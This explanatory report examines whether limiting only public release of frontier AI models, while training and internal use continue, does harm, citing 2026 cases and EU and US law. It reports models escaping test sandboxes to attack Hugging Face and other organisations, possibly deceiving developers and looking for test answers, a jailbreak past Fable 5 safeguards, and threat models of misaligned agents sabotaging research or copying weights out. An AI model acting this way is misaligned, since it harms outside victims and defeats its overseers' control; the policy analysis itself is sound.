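# Why restricting AI deployment while leaving frontier training unrestricted can be harmful

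## The stages of an AI model and the case against limiting only the last one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these models in stages. Public deployment, or release, comes near the end, when a company offers the model to customers or the general public. It is the easiest stage for outsiders to see, and the one that companies and governments have usually held back when a model looked dangerous. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. That June, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (see "What emergency orders and laws restricted in 2025 and 2026").

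Some researchers think that this kind of caution can backfire. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes their case at length. The post appeared around the start of July 2026 on a secondary blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It argues that if a company holds back release and changes nothing else, its strongest models keep helping to build their successors inside the company, while everyone outside falls behind. Whether this objection holds depends on what happens to a model before release.

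### From random numbers to a public product

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a short program that combines them with other numbers representing the input text. Howard (2024) explains how developers arrive at the weights in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. In pre-training, the first stage, the weights start out random. The program takes in a stretch of text, predicts the next word and compares its prediction with the word that follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. A very large number of repetitions produces a base model, which has picked up a great deal of knowledge from predicting text but does little except continue the text it receives. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, counted in FLOP, and a law can set a compute threshold above which duties or limits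 apply. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can run any of them before training ends.

Later training makes the base model useful. Fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, starting from the base model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of a current model's ability to work alone for hours comes from this stage. In 2024, Howard estimated that the base model accounted for more than 99% of all training computation, but developers have since put a lot more computing power into reinforcement learning. A regulator who watches only the first training run can therefore miss a large jump in ability afterwards.

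Developers and outside evaluators can test a model at an early checkpoint, before staff get access to it, or in the last weeks before release. They measure what the model can do, including whether it can write malware or help with a pathogen, and how well its safeguards hold. A test in the last weeks before release comes too late to prevent anything the model has already done inside the company.

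Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the internal copy may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers later get. The company can also use it for its most valuable job, AI research automation, which means using AI models to do the research and engineering that produce better AI models. This stage can last for months. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began internal use of the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026 and had still not released the model four months later.

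On 7 April, six weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos internally, it published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, and launched Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Glasswing gave a chosen set of technology partners access to Mythos so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. This is selective access, in which chosen outsiders, such as security firms, evaluators or a government, can use a model that the public cannot.

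In public deployment the weights normally stay on computers that the company controls. Users send in text and get text back, and they lose access when the company switches the service off. Publishing the weights is a further step, and nobody can take it back. Anyone can copy the file, and Howard stresses that no technical means exists to confine it to a particular group or to stop people retraining it. Retraining can be very cheap. Howard's example is Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that its makers produced with about 0.03% of the original training time, and that no longer gave the Chinese government's official answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang. (Howard reserves the word "release" for publishing weights. Here it has its more common meaning, public deployment.)

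| Stage | Who can use the model | What a regulator could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The team that runs the training | The run itself, or the supply of computing power for it |
| Later training | The same team and its testers | Further training of an existing model |
| Testing | Company testers, sometimes outside evaluators or a government body | Any move to the next stage before the tests are complete |
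| Internal deployment | Staff, and AI agents working for them | All use beyond safety testing, or only use for AI research |
| Selective access | Chosen outsiders | Access for some or all of these partners |
| Public deployment | Customers or the general public | The whole service, or particular uses of it |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone with enough hardware | The act of publishing, but not the copying that follows |

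### Stopping release and nothing else

A deployment-only restriction is a rule or decision that delays or forbids public deployment but leaves training and internal deployment unchanged. A government can impose one or a company can adopt one itself, and either can combine it with selective access. If the company keeps improving its models while the restriction is in place, it widens the internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability, or in months, between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use.

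A training pause is nearly the reverse of a deployment restriction. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes a version in which the government would make companies use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. The companies would have none left to train new models, but the public would keep the models it already had.

A limit on internal use restricts the company's own staff. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that staff should use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the developer registers it with an auditor. The developer could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a narrower rule at the end of November 2026. He suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during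 which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Under this rule, staff could still use the model for other work.

A ban on particular uses can apply at any stage. It forbids an activity, such as designing a bioweapon, and leaves people free to use the model for everything else.

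Actual measures do not always fit one of these descriptions. The export controls on Claude Fable may have delayed Anthropic's own use of the model as well as its release, as *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relays a report that companies' own employees would have only limited access to a model during a 30-day government review, which would make the review a short limit on internal use too. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A regulator or court may therefore apply a rule that looks deployment-only more broadly.

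### How the argument arose

The argument began in January 2025 as a criticism of when AI models are tested. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, criticised safety policies that centred on testing a model just before release, including METR's own earlier work. Such tests suit cars, toys and medicines, where the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company (METR's list of dangers is in "Harm that can occur before a model is released").

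METR also noted that a company can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing the service, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use. But once the weights exist, someone may steal them, even if the company never trains the model further. So METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, tighten security earlier and disclose more about unreleased models. It thought tests before release were probably still necessary.

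Bengio and Stix (2025) also raised the worry about private, internal AI development in a Time magazine article, *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*. Writing for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. On this view, a check at release is not enough, and earlier checks should be added.

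*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that the delay itself can do harm. It is mainly concerned that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could take over, or that a small group could use AI to seize extreme power. It argues that the decisive moment in both cases comes early. A model used inside the company does the research that produces the next model, and so shapes that model's goals. If the first model is misaligned, its successor probably will be too, and a safety check when the successor is ready for the public comes too late. Meanwhile, the delay keeps the public and most of government from seeing how far the technology has come. The paper therefore advises against delaying public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment.

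The author calls the recommendation tentative and the post less polished than usual, and is "far from confident" that policies of this kind do net harm. The author also concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term. Release lets rivals use the model in their own AI research or train on its outputs (distillation), which the author thinks may be its biggest drawback. A delay might also be a useful political step toward limits on internal use, but the author asks supporters to say so if that is their plan.

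By the end of 2026, a blunter version of the argument had appeared. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that staff at both companies feared their unreleased models were not safe to release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argued the same day that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argued on 2 December that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it has even less justification for letting that model build its successor.

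That inference holds better for some risks than for others. A model that obeys its users but is easy to trick into helping with a bioweapon is much more dangerous when millions of strangers can use it than when only a few hundred vetted engineers can. Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch such a trick would also miss a group of rogue agents inside the data center. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on the quality of monitoring, so a company that watched its own staff and agents far more closely than it could watch its customers would have a reply.

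### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Serious harm can arise before release, for instance if someone steals the weights or if a misaligned model does real work inside the company. See "Harm that can occur before a model is released".
2. Internal models speed up the making of stronger ones, because companies use them for AI research. See "How unreleased models speed up the building of the next ones".
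3. A release limit slows neither enough. The company keeps its chips, its staff and the model. See "What a release ban does to computing power, income and rivals".
4. A release limit deprives outsiders of knowledge, defence and influence: they cannot study the model, protect themselves with it or press for rules on something they have not seen. See "What outsiders lose, and what selective access gives back".
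5. These costs can exceed the misuse that the limit prevents. See "What release limits do prevent".

The first three premises, if true, make a release limit a weak measure, which is roughly METR's position, but a weak measure might still do enough good to be worth having. To show that the limit is harmful, the argument also needs the fourth and fifth premises. These are harder to establish because they require weighing a loss spread over the whole of society against attacks that may never happen. The third premise could also be false, because if a company funds its training runs from sales, a long enough ban on sales will slow the training too.

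The fifth premise says "can", and the answer may differ from one model to the next. *Beware delaying public deployment* judges the risk of global catastrophe from Mythos to be low enough that an early release would have been better, but allows that later models may present real trade-offs. It also estimates that, for preventing misuse, delay is good in the near term, unclear over roughly one to five years, and probably bad beyond that.

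Someone who accepts all five premises must still choose whether a company should close the internal-public gap by releasing models sooner or by limiting its own training and use. "Limits on training" and "Limits on using new models for AI research" cover the second option.

Howard would reject part of the first premise, arguing that weights are only numbers and that training them harms nobody until someone connects the model to the world. On this view, the law should regulate deployment and leave training alone. METR's point about theft is a fair answer. But Howard counts internal deployment as deployment and sees no safety reason to treat it differently from external deployment, so even this argument against regulating training doesn't support a rule that covers only public release.

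Bostrom (2026) comes closer to the opposite advice. In a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom weighs the question from the standpoint of the people it would affect and finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This supports holding models back at the last stage only if "full deployment" means release to the public. If the pause also covers the company's own use of the model, Bostrom's advice is compatible with the AI Futures post on that point, and the two differ over how fast to train.

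## What emergency orders and laws restricted in 2025 and 2026

In the emergencies of 2026, officials and companies mostly restricted the release of models. No government stopped a training run, although some companies voluntarily delayed training (see "Limits on training"). Several measures did go further than restricting deployment. The US order against Anthropic's models in June locked some of the company's own staff out of them, and recent laws in Europe and the United States require companies to assess and report on models they have not released. Governments have much less power to make a company stop using an unreleased model.

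### From Mythos to the Hugging Face breach

In the first case of the year, Anthropic restricted deployment of its own model without an order. It withheld Claude Mythos in April but continued development and kept using the model internally, as it had since February. Project Glasswing gave access to about 150 selected organisations, according to the blog of Pickaxe, a software vendor, which is a weak source for the count.

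On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and described it as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". It released Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the Commerce Department intervened. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the United States. The controls covered every location abroad and every foreign person inside the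 country. Lutnick's stated reason was possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters account of the letter relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets Commerce inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about semiconductors bound for China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Commerce had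 never before applied export controls to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models, including the company's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, answered in a statement reproduced on the blog thezvi that both the government and the partner that found the bypass thought it was serious. He also said that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If Anthropic's tests are right, the ban gave little protection against this technique, because anyone could get the same help from models that nobody had restricted.

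On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable, as Fortune (2026) reported. For a few days, the only version anyone outside Anthropic could use was the one with fewer safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and give Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests than before.

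The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing on 1 July, describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes it as a limit on the initial release that OpenAI accepted at the government's request. A company can refuse a request, but refusing would have looked risky after 12 June. In both accounts, the measure limited who outside OpenAI could have the model.

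In July OpenAI disclosed the next emergency, in which models it was testing internally for hacking ability had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) explained a week later that the other was a more capable research prototype that the company had never intended to release. A ban on releasing the prototype would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

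OpenAI did restrict internal use by deactivating and encrypting the prototype and closing it to its own researchers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had described pausing another unreleased model after a separate incident a day before the disclosure (see "Limits on using new models for AI research"). In a similar case at Anthropic, Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

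### Whether the June order touched internal use and training

An export control restricts access based on a person's nationality, regardless of the model's stage of development, so an order aimed at foreign spies also applied inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a ban on access by any foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The order therefore restricted internal deployment, at least for those employees.

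It is harder to tell how many people this was. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of the labs' engineers out of their own best models. That is probably an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers are now US citizens and US export rules do not ordinarily count permanent residents as foreign persons. Without the text of the letter, though, outsiders cannot check which definition applied. Anthropic wrote of disabling the models for customers and users and did not mention its American staff. An employer has records of its employees' nationality, so Anthropic could have separated its staff by nationality, which it could not do with its customers.

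The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, whom thezvi quotes, remarked that by excluding foreign staff, the order plausibly became the first regulation, though an accidental one, of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Ball is right that the order affected this kind of work, but the effect was probably modest, because the order did not restrict any other Anthropic model and foreign staff could still use Claude Opus 4.8 for the same research.

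As Anthropic described it, the order restricted access to two finished models and did not limit training. Anthropic trained its new classifier while the order was in force. Its *Newsroom* lists the launch of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, beside the notice of Fable's return, which indirectly suggests that other work continued. The order also unintentionally cut some of the company's researchers off from their best tool for nineteen days. This may have slowed the next model slightly, but no public record shows by how much.

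### Duties under the EU AI Act

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows, through a section-by-section reading of the legal texts, that several duties already apply to internal deployment and a few apply during training. The paper starts from the common view that frontier regulation focuses mainly on systems deployed to external users, but its evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the duties before release are vague and hard to check.

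The EU AI Act attaches duties to two events. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model on the EU market for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, which under Article 3(11) includes the provider's own use. A company could therefore bring an AI system under the Act by using it in its European offices, even if the system had no customers.

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Article 2(1)(a) ties these duties to placing a model on the market and does not mention putting it into service. Kwon and Casper argue that the duties can still apply to internal use, citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. Under the recital, if a company builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff seldom use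 a model without connecting it to tools, code and computing infrastructure, which makes it part of a system, so on this reading the Act covers most of the models that companies use for internal work.

The reading is reasonable, but a company could contest it. The same recital excludes a provider's own model when the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, under the recital, models with systemic risk, which include frontier models, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding themselves, and this boundary remains untested.

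Companies can also appeal to the Act's exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this narrowly and say it would cover a model built to study deception in the laboratory but not one that speeds up the development of commercial models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. That exemption should therefore end once a company starts to rely on the model for real work. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

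Some of the Act's duties begin during training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that companies can use to show that they comply. The code goes further than the Act, requiring signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development, and to evaluate the model again when its training compute, inference compute or access to tools changes enough. The duty to report serious incidents also applies throughout the model's life, so a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if the company never releases the model.

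The most detailed document, the Model Report, is not due until a signatory places a model on the market. It includes the model's evaluation results and goes to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper conclude, regulators mostly see the company's safety framework, which gives a high-level description of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should owe the Model Report at that point too. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a company can adopt the interpretation that requires less of it.

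The Commission's strongest remedy is to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require a company to reduce a risk and fine the company up to 3% of yearly sales. The Act does not give the Commission an express power to halt a training run.

### Duties under state and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so giving access only to selected business partners can also require a report.

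SB 53 deals with internal use separately. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review these assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and note whether internal use was involved. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. None of these provisions requires a company to get permission to train or use a model.

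New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, has nearly the same provisions on internal use. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection for whistleblowers. New York also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, so the duty can apply before training begins. From registration, the state learns which companies to watch, but not which models they have or what those models can do.

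Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that it requires incident reports under the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and New York. They also criticise some state laws for limiting how officials can share what they learn about internal use, since a report about a national security risk is of little help if it stays in an Illinois state agency. California allows more sharing, and its officials may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

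President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework through which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides through classified benchmarks which models are covered, and it designs the access arrangements with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order expressly creates no licensing regime. As written, it provides only for a check before release, but Fortune relayed a report of limits on employees' access during the review, which would extend the check to internal use.

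One proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes close to the release-only pattern. The Senate bill, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even if they had released nothing. But its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the law for years with a purely internal model without triggering the ban.

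### Testing the three gaps on the Hugging Face breach

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses they found into three gaps. Their paper predates the July breach by six months, so the breach is a useful test of their account.

They call one gap scope ambiguity, meaning that a law may leave it unclear whether internal use counts at all. The California and New York laws, for example, use the word "extensively" without defining it, so a company cannot tell whether it refers to hours of use, the number of staff or how far the company relies on the results. In the EU, it is unclear where research ends and operation begins.

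This ambiguity hardly mattered in California, because the duty to report an incident there does not depend on whether the model was in extensive use. It depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena examine closely. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

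Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, since they got past its restrictions and looked for the answers to their test, but nobody outside the company knows whether they tried to hide this. The condition about what the evaluation was designed to elicit is arguably met, because OpenAI meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. They think increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to show, because the damage was small and far from mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. They conclude that the breach was arguably not reportable.

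The case for reporting is stronger than they allow. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The breach was a small instance of both, and a cautious lawyer at OpenAI might well have advised reporting it. But the developer makes that judgement first, and a law meant to produce information should not require a company to decide what an incident proved before telling anyone about it. In July the question arose mainly in California, since the New York law had not taken effect and Illinois had only just passed its own.

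EU law applies differently to the two models. OpenAI has its strongest case for an exemption with the prototype, which it was testing and had never placed on the market. Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model both seem to protect such testing, though the protection would be weaker if OpenAI's staff had also been using the prototype to develop commercial products. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with the "pre-release" prototype. If Sol was already on the EU market during the test, exemptions that end at market entry cannot easily cover it.

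Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The breach reached the real world, but the Act uses this phrase for tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed test. The research exemption therefore probably covers the prototype test by itself, but probably not everything that happened. If the models were within scope, the breach would fit the Code of Practice's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches much better than it fits California's definition, because the duty does not require bodily injury or proof of deception.

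Another gap comes from what Kwon and Casper call static compliance criteria. Many rules are designed for a finished product checked at fixed times, but a company can change an internal model every day by retraining it on the company's own code, connecting it to new tools or splitting it into variants. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March the system may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough for the company to call material.

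The breach only partly fits this account. OpenAI was running a new evaluation when the harm occurred, so a shortage of evaluations was not the problem. But for the test, it had turned off safeguards that its public products have. A regulator would have learned little about the version that took part in the attack from an earlier assessment of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The breach supports the claim about information asymmetry much more strongly. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and journalists learn about it whether or not the company cooperates. They can't do this with an internal model, and even a regulator with the power to demand documents has to know what to ask for. In this case the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the cause. If the models had broken into a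 less watchful organisation, the public might have learned of it later or not at all, although OpenAI's own security team had also noticed the activity.

Even a mandatory report might not have filled the gap. The state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list questions, several of them from Casper, that such a summary would leave unanswered: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen smaller incidents of the same kind before. OpenAI answered some of these questions in voluntary updates and brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models behaved. A less cooperative company could have kept quiet, and Arnold and Llerena worry that voluntary disclosure draws more scrutiny to the companies that are open.

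### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

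This had not formally become an investigation by early December, though some headlines called it one. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether any of the organisations hit were in the EU.

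Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers contest whether the Act applies to these tests at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that, even with the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the Commission could ask whether a company with models on the European market had properly assessed the risks of its work on other models, without having to show that the Act regulates every laboratory test. If that argument succeeds, the Act will apply well before a model's release without any change to its text. Otherwise, the exemption will cover some of the riskiest things that frontier companies do.

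The table sets out what each measure did, or would do, at each stage.

| Measure | Training | Internal use | Selective access | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's withholding of Mythos, April 2026 | No limit | No limit | Open to Glasswing partners | None |
| Commerce Department order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June 2026 | No limit | Ban for foreign-national staff | Ban, with an exception for some Mythos 5 users from 26 June | Ban in effect |
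| Restriction on GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | No known limit | No known limit | No known limit | Limited at first |
| OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | No known limit | End of all use of the prototype | None planned | None planned |
| US voluntary framework | No limit | Reported limit on staff access during review | Early access for the government | Up to 30 days of review, if the company agrees |
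| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice to the Commission at the compute threshold; risk assessment during development | Incident reports; other duties if the model counts as placed on the market | Full duties once the model is on the market | Model Report; power to restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California SB 53 | No limit | Risk review before "extensive" use; quarterly summaries; incident reports | Transparency report | Transparency report |
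| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Registration before development | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Illinois SB 315, passed May 2026 | No known limit | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Code, data and weights on request | Code, data and weights on request | Ban if the developer does not comply | Ban if the developer does not comply |

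## Harm that can occur before a model is released

Serious harm can occur before a model is released, as it did when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR's January 2025 post describes three pre-release dangers: theft of the model, misuse by an insider, and the model acting on aims its developers did not intend.

### Why possession can be dangerous

An AI model works as soon as its weights exist, so the company can use it, or a thief can steal it, long before it has a customer. Testing just before sale works for cars because a car that fails can stay in the factory, where it endangers almost nobody. METR accepts that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But it prefers to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments demand strong security from the researchers and developers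 themselves. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for several hazardous industries, including those for biological agents, toxins and new pesticides, and found that limits on access and use inside the organisation recurred.

Unlike a pathogen, which can infect a technician who drops the vial, model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a weak model's weights are hardly worth stealing. Possessing a model is dangerous only if it is capable enough that a thief, an employee or the model itself could use its capabilities to do great damage.

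Training is also harder to undo than release, because thieves can still take the saved weights after a run stops. The company could delete the weights, but it would lose an expensive model, and its researchers would still know how to train it. OpenAI encrypted its prototype after the Hugging Face breach, which makes the model harder to steal, but a copy still exists.

### Theft

To steal a model, an attacker has to get into the company's systems and copy the weights. The attacker can then run the copy on other hardware, where the company cannot monitor it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. METR also mentions a slower route, in which the attacker takes the company's algorithmic secrets and uses them to train a new model.

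A dangerous model can leak even if the company never releases it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that a company may find in testing that a model is too dangerous to release, or may deliberately build a dangerous model to study it.

Limiting a model's release does somewhat change the odds that it will be stolen. A company needs fewer computers to run a model that only its staff use, so it has fewer copies to guard. METR concedes that secrecy about a model also gives some protection, though it did little to protect Mythos, since Anthropic published a long system card on it. However, a foreign government that wants to use a withheld model may have to steal it, whereas anyone can pay to use a released one.

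Public evidence of such thefts is thin. CFG's example is LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights spread online in 2023. Meta had already given the weights to approved researchers, so the leak is better evidence of how fast weights can spread than of whether thieves can break into a company. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Still, evaluators like METR are outsiders with selective access, so thieves could target them too.

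The case for worrying about theft therefore depends less on past thefts than on how much a state with skilled hackers would want the weights. Anthropic evidently worries about security. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security (see "Limits on training").

### Misuse by insiders

A rogue employee could use an internal model to carry out an attack. Stix and colleagues also describe an employee who tampers with a training run so that later models stay loyal to that person. METR is concerned about AI companies' leaders too, because it doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI.

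Insiders may also have access to a more dangerous model than any customer has. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers normally train a model further before release so that it refuses harmful requests, but an employee with access to the helpful-only version can get help with them without a jailbreak.

Limiting release does not remove the risks that exist before release, and it prolongs the period when only insiders have the model. That period can be long even without a limit. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues.

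However, a company knows who its employees are and can log what they do. Stix and colleagues list these scenarios as outside the scope of their study and do not estimate how likely they are. An insider could plausibly mount a serious cyberattack with a current model, but would need a much stronger model, one that nobody outside the company could match, to seize lasting power. The danger of such a seizure therefore grows with the gap between internal and public models, which a release limit tends to widen.

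### Misaligned behaviour in training and internal use

METR warns that a misaligned agent working inside a company could sabotage the company's research, copy its weights to outside computers or win over human supporters, and that some of this could happen while the model is still in training. A release limit keeps such a model away from customers, which restricts how many copies run and what they can access, but it doesn't restrict the copies running inside the company.

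Of the three dangers, this one has the most evidence, nearly all of it from 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in hacking evaluations built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access to the real internet.

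One of the four cases, a break-in in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. Anthropic did not know about the break-in when it released Opus 4.6, so a safety check at release could not have taken it into account.

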